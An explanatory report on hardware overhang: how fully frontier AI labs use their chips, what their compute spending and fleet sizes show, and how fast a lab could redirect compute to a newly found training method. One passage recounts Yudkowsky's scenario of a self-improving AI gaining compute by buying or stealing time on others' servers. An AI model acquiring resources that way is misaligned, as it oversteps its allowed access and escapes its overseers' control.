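# Full compute use at AI labs and the cost of moving it to a new method

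## Idle hardware, busy hardware and the question they raise

Frontier AI labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the few companies that build the most capable AI systems. Their main physical input is compute, or computing capacity, which people measure either in chips or in calculations performed (FLOP, short for floating-point operations). A lab's fleet is all the AI chips it can use at a given time, whether owned or rented. A large fleet costs billions of dollars, so a lab has a strong reason to keep all of it in use.

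Suppose every chip in a lab's fleet is in use when a researcher finds a training method that gets as much from one unit of compute as the current method gets from ten. Can the lab use it to build a much stronger system at once? The lab already has the chips, but they are all doing other work, so it may be unable to, or may have to wait or give something up. Writers on how abruptly AI might advance have argued about versions of this question since at least 2010. Most of the early writers were not considering a modern lab, and their term "hardware overhang" now covers several different situations.

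### What the chips are doing

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a training run sets their values. The chips process a batch of examples and calculate how far the model's output is from the target and how each parameter should change to bring it closer. They then make those changes and start the next batch. In a large run, each chip handles a slice of the data or of the model, and the chips exchange results at every step, so thousands of them work as one machine.

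Rough arithmetic shows why these runs need so many chips and take so long. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 calculations a second. If 40% of that goes into useful work, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take one H100 about 8,000 years, and 30,000 of them a little over three months. Adding chips shortens the run only up to a point, because each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced.

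Most experiments are also training runs, only smaller. To test a change, a researcher trains one model with it and one without, compares them, and then repeats the comparison at a larger size, because gains in small models sometimes vanish in big ones. A test can take anything from a few chips for a day to thousands of chips for weeks, and a lab runs many tests at once.

The remaining kind of work is inference, which means running a finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. The parameters of a large model do not fit in one chip's memory, so each copy occupies several chips, and a popular product needs many copies. Unlike a training run, inference continues for as long as customers send requests.

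Training a model takes vastly more compute than running one copy of it. According to a comment on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, one training run can therefore take the world from nobody having a certain capability to anyone with the parameters being able to run many copies. The chips that trained the model are enough to run many copies of it at once, if their owner has no other use for them.

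### The idle-hardware scenarios, 2010 to 2014

The older scenario starts from a dispute about what was holding AI back. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined an argument that several prominent AI researchers had made in various forms. The argument was that processing power beyond that of the human brain would become cheap within a few decades, and that somebody would write software with human-level abilities within about two decades after that, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Critics mostly attacked the second step, arguing that people could own a fast machine without knowing how to program it.

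Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right. Sandberg (2010) summarized their talk in *Why early singularities are softer*. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its builders can afford, such as a future counterpart of Google's servers or of Sequoia, an American supercomputer. Little computing power will remain for extra copies, and further progress can go no faster than the supply of hardware grows. If software is the limit, hardware will have been sufficient for years, and still improving, by the time researchers find the right idea. Whoever has the idea can then immediately run many copies of the AI, or fast ones, or big ones. Sandberg called this surplus computing power a "hardware overhang". He concluded, against the usual intuition, that pessimists about software should expect AI to arrive late and very suddenly,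 and that a late but smooth arrival is hard to argue for coherently.

Salamon (2011), who like Shulman worked at the Singularity Institute, made the same point about speed. Anyone can move software to whatever hardware is available, so if software is the bottleneck, the first human-level programs may run far faster than human thought.

Chess offers one measurement of how large such a surplus can get. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post, describes tests of the chess engine Stockfish 8 at ever lower processor speeds. The program dropped to the level of the former world champion Garry Kasparov only at 68 million instructions a second, about what a 486, a desktop processor of the early 1990s, delivers at 100 MHz. At its widest, the gap between the hardware of the day and what the better software would have needed was slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.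 The gap was smaller on still older machines, since no algorithm does much with very little hardware. Chess is a narrow case, and nobody knows whether general intelligence leaves comparable room. But the example does show that machines need not be idle to have such a surplus. The owners of those 486s were writing letters and keeping accounts on them, and the surplus lay in what the machines could have done with other software.

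In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked whether an AI that improves itself can use each improvement to make the next. He compared the process to a nuclear pile, where the reaction depends on whether each neutron releases more than one other. In his fastest scenario, the AI gains orders of magnitude in computing power before anybody has to build a new chip factory, either by rewriting its own code or by buying or stealing time on clustered servers. His analysis does not include what the servers' owners lose, although they presumably had other uses for the machines.

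Two other passages in the same paper describe situations closer to that of a present-day lab. In a footnote, Yudkowsky worried about an incautious group that already has a lot of computing power, gets excited about early results, and runs its AI on a hundred thousand times as much hardware as before. Because the group that makes the discovery already owns the hardware, it doesn't need to buy or steal any. Elsewhere he discussed an objection he had heard mainly from friends, that the first advanced AI might already be running on a large fraction of all available computing power and so be hard to speed up. He found this case hard to analyze because he expected AI to depend much more on algorithms than on hardware, but he could not rule it out for a large agency that had used huge amounts of hardware from the beginning. He also noted that a system that makes up for poor algorithms with a lot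 of hardware stands to gain more when somebody improves the algorithms, and he was uncertain about the overall effect.

The fullest treatment is by Bostrom (2014), in the chapter of *Superintelligence* titled "The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion". When somebody creates human-level software, enough computing power may already exist to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. Bostrom called this a hardware overhang, defining it much as Sandberg had. He then described how a project could get that computing power over different timescales. In the short term, it can get twice the computers by spending twice as much, and cloud services let it avoid waiting for delivery, though a secretive project may prefer its own machines. Somewhat later the price rises, because investors bid for the existing machines until one more copy of the AI costs about as much as it earns. A project with no rival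 might keep the price down because it would be the only buyer of its kind. Later still, manufacturers build more machines.

Bostrom concluded that buying more computing power might easily add several orders of magnitude, "depending on how hardware-frugal the project was before expansion". He estimated that a million dollars could scale up a program that runs on a personal computer by a factor of thousands, but that scaling up one that already fills a supercomputer would be far more expensive. An early reader, commenting on *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's post on the chapter, argued that it would be surprising for a project to reach human level without already using a lot of hardware, if hardware is cheap, helpful and able to some extent to replace good software.

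In the scenarios of those years, the discoverer holds only a small share of the world's computers. Other people hold the rest and use them for work that matters little to the story, and the discoverer can get them through money or stealth. Bostrom's bidding war is the only case in which the existing work has a value that somebody has to outbid. A frontier lab in 2026 is closer to the exception that Yudkowsky found hard to analyze. It has spent heavily on hardware from early on, it holds a good part of the world's best chips, and a new method would displace the lab's own work.

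### Three senses of "overhang"

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) gives the standard definition of a hardware overhang as a situation in which, by the time someone has written the software for powerful AI, the world already has a lot of hardware that can be "diverted" to it. AI Impacts adds that one powerful AI system would then probably mean many of them. In the opposite case, the software is written while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so the first powerful AI is expensive and stays rare for a while.

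Usage of the term has changed a good deal since. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a short forum post, reports that researchers use several definitions, and that the author's friends gave different answers when asked. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, which the post does not consider a useful concept. It proposes instead that there is an overhang to the extent that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up, and suggests that people avoid the term or define it each time. LessWrong's *computing overhang* page emphasizes new algorithms that use existing computing power far more efficiently than before, so that a general AI needs only a small fraction of the hardware within easy reach.

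For the question of a busy lab, the useful distinction is in what the chips are doing on the day before the discovery.

A lab's chips may be idle. If the lab uses them for a new method, it pays for electricity and some setup. Idle chips are the clearest case of spare capacity, meaning chips that a lab can use for a new method without stopping other work.

The chips may be in use, but the lab can still divert them by stopping or scaling down whatever runs on them. The move takes time and engineering work, and the lab loses what the chips would otherwise have produced.

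The spare chips may also be ones that money could buy but nobody has bought yet. *Are we in an AI overhang?* uses "overhang" in this sense, to discuss how much further spending on a single system could rise. For an upper range, it cites the Apollo Program, which took a share of national output worth about a trillion dollars today, and the $100 trillion companies that transformative AI might make possible. These sums measure willingness to pay, but factories need time to make the chips. A lab in a hurry has to rent chips that already exist, and if those are in use, compute is still diverted from existing work, but at another company.

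Writers easily shift between these senses, which can lead them to the wrong conclusion. An overhang can exist even when no chips are idle. AI Impacts defines it by the hardware that somebody can divert, or "repurpose" in its longer explanation, and a lab can divert busy chips as well as idle ones. When every chip is in use, the lab has to give up some current work and wait before it can exploit the overhang. If the loss and the delay were small enough, the lab would be in nearly the same position as one with a warehouse of unused machines.

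This point has carried some weight in policy debates. Some people worried about AI used to argue for advancing it as fast as possible to keep the hardware busy. They reasoned that if the smartest AIs always needed nearly all of the world's computing hardware, no single breakthrough could suddenly release thousands of powerful and very fast ones, and society would have time to adapt. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, recounts this argument and rejects the advice as suicidal, because researchers are so far from knowing how to make such systems safe. The argument also assumes that the hardware is full because the best AI cannot run on less. A lab's fleet may be full for the weaker reason that its managers found something worth doing with every chip, and they can set that work aside when something better turns up.

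### What decides the matter

How fast a lab can move compute to a new method it has discovered depends on four things: how much compute the method needs, how much the lab has spare, how quickly it can reassign the rest, and the value of the work that loses chips to the new method. An invented example shows how these interact.

Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips, and a new method needs 3 million chip-days to produce the much stronger system, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. Some chips are spare even in a full fleet, because jobs end all the time. If 2,000 are spare, the run would take 1,500 days on those alone, which is more than four years. It would take 30 days on the entire fleet, if the method can spread over that many chips and the lab is willing to shut down its products and all its other research for a month.

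Neither extreme is likely. Suppose instead that the lab stops one large training run and frees 40,000 chips, but its engineers need 30 days to get the new method working on them. The spare chips do 60,000 chip-days of work in that time, and the combined 42,000 chips need another 70 days for the remaining 2.94 million, so the system is ready on day 100. If the engineers had needed only one day, it would have been ready on about day 72. The switching cost is the time and engineering that such a move requires, plus the progress lost, and here the delay alone is about four weeks.

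The answer depends most on how much compute the method needs. If it needed 60,000 chip-days instead of 3 million, the 2,000 spare chips would finish the job in a month, and it would hardly matter what the other 98,000 were doing.

This arithmetic leaves out the opportunity cost, the value of the displaced work, which decides whether the lab stops the 40,000-chip run. That value also depends on the discovery. A half-finished run under the old method loses much of its value once the lab can get the same model from a tenth of the compute. But the discovery doesn't immediately change what the chips serving paying customers earn.

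## Where a frontier lab's compute goes and how fully it is used

Labs seldom publish how they divide their chips between paying customers and research, so outsiders have had to infer it from leaked investor documents, a few stock-market filings and satellite images of data centers. The most detailed account of a frontier lab covers OpenAI in 2024 and comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI.

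### OpenAI's compute in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI began with figures that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and that reporters later saw. For the whole of 2024, they were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it doubled the research figure to about $2 billion. It then combined research with training, because outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between them, and got about $5 billion for R&D compute, which covers experiments, data generation and training but not serving users. All these sums are payments to cloud companies, and they cover nearly all the compute OpenAI used that year because it owned few chips.

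The institute then separated out the final training runs, which produce the models that a lab releases. It counted the models that OpenAI released or announced between about the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, to allow for the months between training and release. For most of them, it estimated the FLOP and converted that into rent. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it had better evidence about the machines, including satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at a rent of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Near the middle of those ranges, 70,000 chips for 125 days at $2 an hour would cost $420 million. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an article for the same institute, gives the total for all the released models as about $500 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute.

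The estimate of one-tenth is rough, mainly because the cost of the final runs is uncertain. The spending total is more reliable. The investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024, but the overall level fits what else is known about OpenAI, which had revenue of about $3.7 billion that year and lost a lot of money. If every GPT-4.5 figure were at the top of its range, that run alone would have cost nearly $1.2 billion, and about three-quarters of R&D compute would still have gone to something else. Any error in the guess about accounting would make the final runs' share smaller. With a three-year period instead of two, R&D compute rises to $6 billion and the final runs fall to about a twelfth of it.

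The $1.8 billion for inference presumably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. This omission doesn't matter for the question of moving compute, because OpenAI could not have reassigned those chips.

By these figures, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to R&D. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

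### Filings by MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic

One company in one year is thin evidence, and Denain and Wu looked for others. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they paid for R&D compute. MiniMax spent $141 million in the twelve months to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the twelve months to June 2025. Both publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate the FLOP of each final run and convert it into money:

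Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × MFU × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. The lower it is, the more chip-hours a given run takes. Denain and Wu did not know the MFU or the price exactly, so they drew both at random from plausible ranges 50,000 times and looked at the spread of results. Final runs came to 22.6% of R&D compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

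Both figures are uncertain. Much of MiniMax's total comes from one family of video models, Hailuo, whose training compute is a rough estimate. Excluding Hailuo's final runs lowers the company's share to about 12%, which is too low because the R&D spending on Hailuo is still counted. Z.ai disclosed only what it paid outside providers. It also owns and leases some equipment, and counting that would lower its share.

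Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to devote a larger share of their R&D compute to final runs, since they can copy what works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this and Z.ai does not, and with data on only three companies, they draw no conclusion. Although OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as the other two, all three used the great majority of their R&D compute on something other than the released models.

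The newest figures come from the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 for a stock-market listing. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that compute is the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The bill for the first half of the year was $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, which is at most 27% of the compute. The outlet estimates that free access to Anthropic's model Claude cost up to another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's internal use of Claude. A year earlier, that share was a little over half.

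So Anthropic's serving share fell over roughly the period in which OpenAI's rose. The two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable, because Anthropic's non-serving share includes staff using Claude for ordinary work, which is inference and may have little to do with research. But the contrast is large enough to suggest that frontier labs have no standard way of dividing their compute, and that managers have a good deal of choice.

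Anthropic also told investors that it works in a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Yet about two-thirds of its compute went to uses other than serving customers. It could have sold more of that capacity, but decided that its internal work was worth more.

An amended filing in November added the third quarter, when compute cost $9.9 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Anthropic spent $5 billion that quarter on short-term contracts for capacity at much higher prices, so the bill grew faster than the number of chips. Compute cost $18.8 billion over the nine months, more than half of all operating costs, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The company manages all this capacity as one pool and does not disclose how it decides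 what share goes to training, research and serving.

OpenAI has also filed for a listing, but confidentially, and has postponed it until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). What the public knows about how OpenAI divides its compute still depends on leaks. SpaceX, which now runs the former xAI as SpaceXAI, went public in June 2026.

### How large the fleets are

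The number of chips a lab could move depends on the size of its fleet as well as how it divides its budget. Epoch AI estimated how many chips five frontier developers had at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same peak speed). The estimates include both owned and rented chips, and combine those used for research, training and inference.

| Lab | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
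|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over several years, as electrical power (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025). For the others, the institute combined occasional power disclosures with financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centers. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies own far more chips than the labs use, and outsiders can't see how much the parents keep for advertising, recommendations and cloud customers. A parent can presumably lend its lab more chips in an emergency, which the table does not account for. SpaceXAI's interval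 is the narrowest but may be the most out of date, because SpaceX has since rented some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

Other estimates differ somewhat from these. In *Compute Forecast*, an appendix to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) estimated OpenAI's fleet at 460,000 H100s at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI later estimated it at 386,000.

A lab with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, at the same time. Training the much larger GPT-4.5 would have needed 2% to 6% of OpenAI's December 2025 fleet. Final runs have presumably also grown since GPT-4.5, but the labs don't publish by how much.

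### Small jobs and large ones

When a lab finds a better method, most of its chips are probably working on something other than the next release. That is true on average over time, but a final training run can take a large share of the chips for some months. Dean estimated that OpenAI rented about 250,000 H100s on average during 2024, so GPT-4.5, which used 40,000 to 100,000, would have held between a sixth and two-fifths of the fleet while it was training and none of it afterwards. A lab that finds a better method during such a run could free a very large block of chips by stopping a single job.

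The rest of the R&D compute goes into experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that the lab never releases. In April 2025, Dean forecast a similar split for the leading lab of 2027, with 35% of its compute in experiments, 20% in data generation, about 20% each in training runs and in serving outside users, and 5 to 10% in running AI systems that do research. The forecast assumed that AI would by then be automating research at great speed.

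Inference and small experiments are easy to divide. A lab can shut down one copy of a model that serves users without disturbing the other copies, and an experiment on 64 chips doesn't depend on other experiments running at the same time. The lab can therefore take chips away from such work a few at a time. This doesn't mean that most research compute goes to small jobs.

The best public evidence on where a lab's compute goes is now three years old. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu et al., 2024) analyzes records from March to August 2023 from two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory. The clusters had 4,704 A100s in total (the Nvidia chip before the H100) and were used only to develop language models. The median job lasted two minutes. In the newer cluster, Kalos, 92.9% of jobs were evaluations, short tests of how well a half-trained model performs,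 but they used only 0.8% of the chip time. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, made up 3.2% of jobs and used 94% of the chip time. Jobs on 256 chips or more used over 96% of it. In the older cluster, pretraining used 69.5% of the chip time.

Different definitions probably explain most of the apparent conflict between this result and the finding that final runs are a minority of R&D compute. Hu and colleagues counted every pretraining job, including those that crashed and those whose models were never released. About 40% of all jobs failed, and the jobs that finished accounted for only 20 to 30% of chip time. Epoch AI's researchers counted only the run behind each released model and assigned everything else, however large, to the remainder. A rehearsal on thousands of chips is therefore an experiment in Epoch AI's accounts but pretraining in Hu and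 colleagues' Shanghai records.

If frontier labs resemble the Shanghai clusters, a few dozen large jobs hold most of the research chips, and thousands of small ones share the rest. Managers in a hurry could then free most of those chips with a few decisions. But the Shanghai laboratory had less than a hundredth as many chips as a frontier lab has today, it served its users from a different cluster, and reinforcement learning has since become a growing part of training. The comparison therefore supports only a guess about how concentrated the work is.

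### Two meanings of "full"

A lab's managers may say its chips are fully used because every chip has a job, while an engineer at the same lab complains that the chips do less than half of what they could. Both can be right, because the managers are counting the chips that have jobs and the engineer is comparing the chips' output with their capacity.

Occupancy is the share of chips assigned to a job, however efficiently the job uses them. MFU is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's calculations. Suppose a lab has 100,000 H100s, each able to do about 10^15 calculations a second. If 96,000 of them have a job, occupancy is 96%. If those jobs run at an average MFU of 30%, they do 96,000 × 0.3 × 10^15, or about 2.9 × 10^19, model calculations a second. At full speed, 28,800 chips could do that, so the lab gets less than 30% of the speed it pays for. But someone who wants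 chips to try a new method can get only the 4,000 idle ones, unless the lab takes some from another job.

No lab comes near an MFU of 100%. At every step of a training run, some chips wait while others finish, and all of them spend time moving numbers in and out of memory while their arithmetic units sit idle. MFU is usually lower during inference, because a model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read all the parameters they use from memory to do comparatively little arithmetic.

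The gap between these kinds of work is large enough to change how many chips a lab needs. In their cost formula, Denain and Wu assume an MFU of 15 to 35% for pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. They assume a lower MFU for this, 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix, because producing the attempts is inference. Using the main text's range, the geometric midpoints are about 23% for pretraining and 10% for reinforcement learning. A job of 10^24 FLOP would then take about 50,000 H100-days as pretraining and about 116,000 as reinforcement learning. With the appendix's range, the reinforcement learning figure would be about 370,000. A lab can therefore fill its fleet by changing the kind of training it does, without doing many more calculations.

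### The memo from xAI

The lowest published MFU for a frontier lab is xAI's, from before it became SpaceXAI. Stephanie Palazzolo reported in The Information, citing a person who saw an internal memo, that the company had around 500,000 Nvidia chips and an MFU of about 11%. A researcher at a rival lab called this appallingly low, but said most of xAI's competitors struggled to get above 40%.

On the memo's numbers, xAI's 500,000 chips were doing the work of 55,000 chips at peak speed. A competitor at 40% MFU could have done the same work with 137,500. xAI's low MFU alone doesn't show how much of its hardware was idle. All 500,000 chips might have been running inefficient jobs, leaving no spare capacity. Or, if the calculation included idle chips, 137,500 might have been running at 40% while the other 362,500 sat idle, which would have been more than enough for a new method. The truth was most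 likely somewhere between these.

Palazzolo attributed this to training being "bursty". Chip use jumps when researchers start a batch of runs, then falls when the runs end and they study the results and decide what to try next. Denain and Wu give other reasons why experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, including failed jobs and debugging. A final run keeps the same settings for months, so engineers have time to tune it and a strong reason to, whereas few would spend a week making a two-day experiment run 20% faster.

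Some of these losses occur when chips have no job to run, for instance while a researcher thinks about the next test. A lab with many researchers can fill much of that time by running one team's jobs while another team is thinking. The other losses happen inside running jobs, and sharing chips among teams doesn't recover them.

### Measurements inside clusters

Records from individual chips can at least partly separate the two kinds of loss, unlike memos and averages. The Shanghai records contain three measures of how busy the same machines were.

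The first, the standard GPU utilization counter, records only whether a chip is executing anything at all, so it can be near 100% while much of the chip's capacity is unused. Its median was 97% in one cluster and 99% in the other. The second measures the share of time that the chip's calculating units are active, and its median was about 40%. MFU was probably lower still, because an active unit may be doing something other than the model's own arithmetic.

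The third measure, electric power, indicates that around 30% of the chips were idle. This is compatible with a median of 99%, because most chips were fully busy by the first counter's standard and most of the others were doing nothing. Hu and colleagues describe a scheduler that reserved most of the clusters for pretraining so that the large jobs would not have to wait. The small evaluation jobs ran on the limited remainder and waited the longest, although they needed the fewest chips. Reservations of this kind may account for part of the idle time. Chips that broke down, or that waited while somebody restarted a crashed run, may account for some of the rest.

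The evaluations also wasted time on the chips assigned to them. In one test of a model's programming ability, the model was producing answers for only about half of the time that the job held the GPU. Loading the model and preparing the data took 29.5% of the time, and checking whether the model's programs worked took another 19%. An ordinary processor does this checking while the GPU sits idle. Hu and colleagues rewrote their evaluation system to move the checking elsewhere and load models more efficiently, which made a round of evaluations up to 1.8 times as fast.

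A more recent study found similar waste in a very different setting, a university cluster. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity of 756 GPUs every second for 31 days in February and March 2026. They looked only at jobs of two hours or more, to exclude debugging and short interactive sessions. For 24% of the time that these jobs held a GPU, no program was loaded on it, for example because the job was still downloading a large model. For another 15%, a program was loaded but calculation, memory traffic and communication all stayed close to zero for at least five seconds at a stretch. The GPUs were active for the remaining 61%, though a GPU counted as active if even one signal was above a low threshold (5% for most signals).

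All of that time counts as occupied because the scheduler had assigned the chips to someone, but nearly two-fifths of it produced nothing. Many of the pauses came right after data moved between a GPU and the rest of its server, or over the network, so Lei and colleagues suspect that programs were often waiting for data.

They warn that their cluster does not represent industry's fleets. The warning deserves some weight, because only 32 of the 756 GPUs were H100s or B200s (the B200 is a later and faster Nvidia chip), and the users were mostly academics with a wide mix of projects. A frontier lab also pays specialists to remove this kind of waste, since a 1% improvement on a fleet of a million chips is worth 10,000 chips. The Shanghai clusters did work closer to a frontier lab's, but they are small and their records are old. The two studies show what can go wrong in a cluster whose chips all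 have jobs, but their percentages probably don't apply to frontier labs.

Inference may take up half of a lab's chips. Palazzolo described it as steadier than training, since developers can run finished models more predictably. Lei and colleagues found that it can also have large gaps in use. They took public records of when requests had reached services at OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and the Chinese developer Qwen, and replayed scaled-down versions on their own machines. Depending on the record, the chips used between 7% and 65% of the total energy while they had the model loaded but were waiting for requests. The replay used a single small model and a fixed number of chips, whereas a commercial service can add and remove chips as demand changes, so the range is a poor guide to any actual lab. But it does show that chips set aside for users can spend much of their time waiting.

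### Why low MFU is not spare capacity

When a lab's MFU is 40%, most of the remaining 60% is not spare capacity, because the lab could not give it to a new method without stopping other work.

While a chip in a large training run waits for results from other chips, its memory still holds its slice of the model and the intermediate results of the current step. To use those waits, a second training job would need room in the same memory for its slice of a different model, and it would have to stop the moment the first job was ready to continue. Even a slight delay would hold up every other chip in the run, perhaps tens of thousands. In the Kalos cluster, half of the chips had more than three-quarters of their memory full. Hu and colleagues concluded that techniques for sharing one chip among several jobs may not suit the development of language models.

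Engineers can recover the loss by finding out why the chips are waiting, then changing how they divide the model among the chips, the order in which results travel, or the code for a single operation. Hu and colleagues' first system for training a model with 123 billion parameters on 2,048 GPUs lost time in communication between chips. A second version divided the work differently and trained about 16% faster, equivalent to adding about 330 chips. This made the run faster but did not free any chips while it was under way. To use the gain for something else, the laboratory would have had to shrink the run or wait for it to finish early.

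The possible gains are sometimes very large. If xAI's memo was right and its chips were busy, raising utilization from 11% to 22% would have doubled the useful output of half a million chips without displacing any work. That is a strong reason to hire engineers, but such improvements are less useful to a lab that has just made a discovery and wants to exploit it this month, because they take time and mostly suit the particular job they were made for.

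A more promising source of compute is the chips that jobs hold but don't use, such as the 24% in the university cluster that had no program loaded. A better scheduler could assign some of them to other work for minutes at a time. That might be enough for evaluations and small experiments, but a large training run needs thousands of chips together for weeks.

Low MFU also means the new method itself needs more chips. The run of 10^26 FLOP would take 30,000 H100s a little over three months at an MFU of 40% and almost a year at 11%.

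## When spare capacity exists

Even a fleet that its managers call full sometimes has spare chips. New hardware arrives, and user demand falls at night. Occasionally a company finds that it ordered too much hardware or that an old data center no longer suits its work. A lab may also halt a training run for reasons unrelated to compute, or try to rent chips elsewhere. These sources differ greatly in size and in how long the chips stay free, and the lab that discovers the new method can't always get access to them.

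### New chips

Growth is the largest regular source of spare capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled each year, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic may grow about as fast in 2026.

If a fleet quadruples every year at a steady rate, after t years it is 4^t times its original size, and the chips added in that time make up 1 − 4^(−t) of it. New chips are 11% of the fleet after one month and 29% after three months, when the fleet has grown by 41%. For OpenAI, three months of growth at this pace from the end of 2025 would add about 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than SpaceXAI had in total.

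The invented lab from earlier has 100,000 chips and a method that needs 3 million chip-days. It used its 2,000 spare chips from the start, added 40,000 from a stopped run after 30 days of engineering, and had the much stronger system on day 100. Suppose instead that it stops nothing, spends the same 30 days on engineering, and then gives the method all the chips that have arrived since the discovery, but no others. If its fleet quadruples each year, the system is ready on about day 120, less than three weeks later than if it had stopped the run.

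That is a favorable case, because it assumes that chips arrive evenly, that the method can use a few hundred more every day, and that nobody else at the lab was counting on them. In practice, capacity arrives in large blocks, when a building gets power and its machines pass their tests. Labs also promise it well in advance. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent a data center from SpaceX and that the extra capacity would directly benefit Claude's subscribers. The same day, it doubled the usage limits of Claude Code, its programming tool, although the chips would only become available over the following weeks. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, quotes a filing in which SpaceX assigned the next expansion of its own newest site to Grok 5, the next version of its model.

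Even so, a lab loses less by diverting chips reserved for future work than by diverting chips already in use. It has nothing to shut down and no half-finished run to abandon, so it loses only the work it would have done. How much that matters depends on whom the lab promised the capacity to. Researchers waiting for a bigger run can keep waiting, but customers who already have higher limits will use them, and the lab would have to turn some of their requests away.

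A discovery can't enlarge the next few deliveries, because the lab ordered them long before. Epoch AI has estimated how long it takes to obtain compute at different levels of spending:

| What the lab has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
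| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new, advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The estimates here are general and draw on examples up to 2025, and buyers in the tighter market of 2026 may well wait longer. Meta once needed six months to add 10,000 A100s to a research cluster. xAI finished its first Colossus data center, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, but Epoch AI treats this as an exception. As a rule of thumb, Epoch adds about a year of lead time for every tenfold increase in compute. For a lab with a million chips, even 10% more would probably require a new data center. If the lab made a discovery today and ordered the chips tomorrow, it would most likely wait a year or more for them.

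Chips also sit idle between sale and operation. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that it took about three months after delivery to start earning money from them, though it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If the usual lag from sale to operation is three months, about 16 million were running, and if it is six months, about 12 million. The other 4 to 8 million were idle, but no lab could have used them because they were still in assembly, in transit or waiting for installation. By comparison, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million available.

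### Quiet hours

In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek described in unusual detail how it uses its inference chips at night. The cloud company Atlas Cloud reproduces the text. During the day, when demand is high, DeepSeek runs inference for its V3 and R1 models on all the servers in the system. When demand falls at night, it runs inference on fewer servers and uses the rest for research and training. Each server, or node, holds eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Over 24 hours on February 27 and 28, inference occupied 278 nodes at the peak and 226.75 on average.

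The average of 226.75 nodes matches the daily cost of $87,072 that the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2025) reported. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, and 226.75 nodes × 8 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072.

DeepSeek needed 2,224 chips for inference at the busiest moment and 1,814 on average. The average surplus was therefore 410 chips, or 18% of the peak, worth a little under $20,000 a day at DeepSeek's assumed rent. The surplus would have been larger than average at night. If all of it fell within eight hours, for example, about 1,230 of the 2,224 chips would have been free during those hours.

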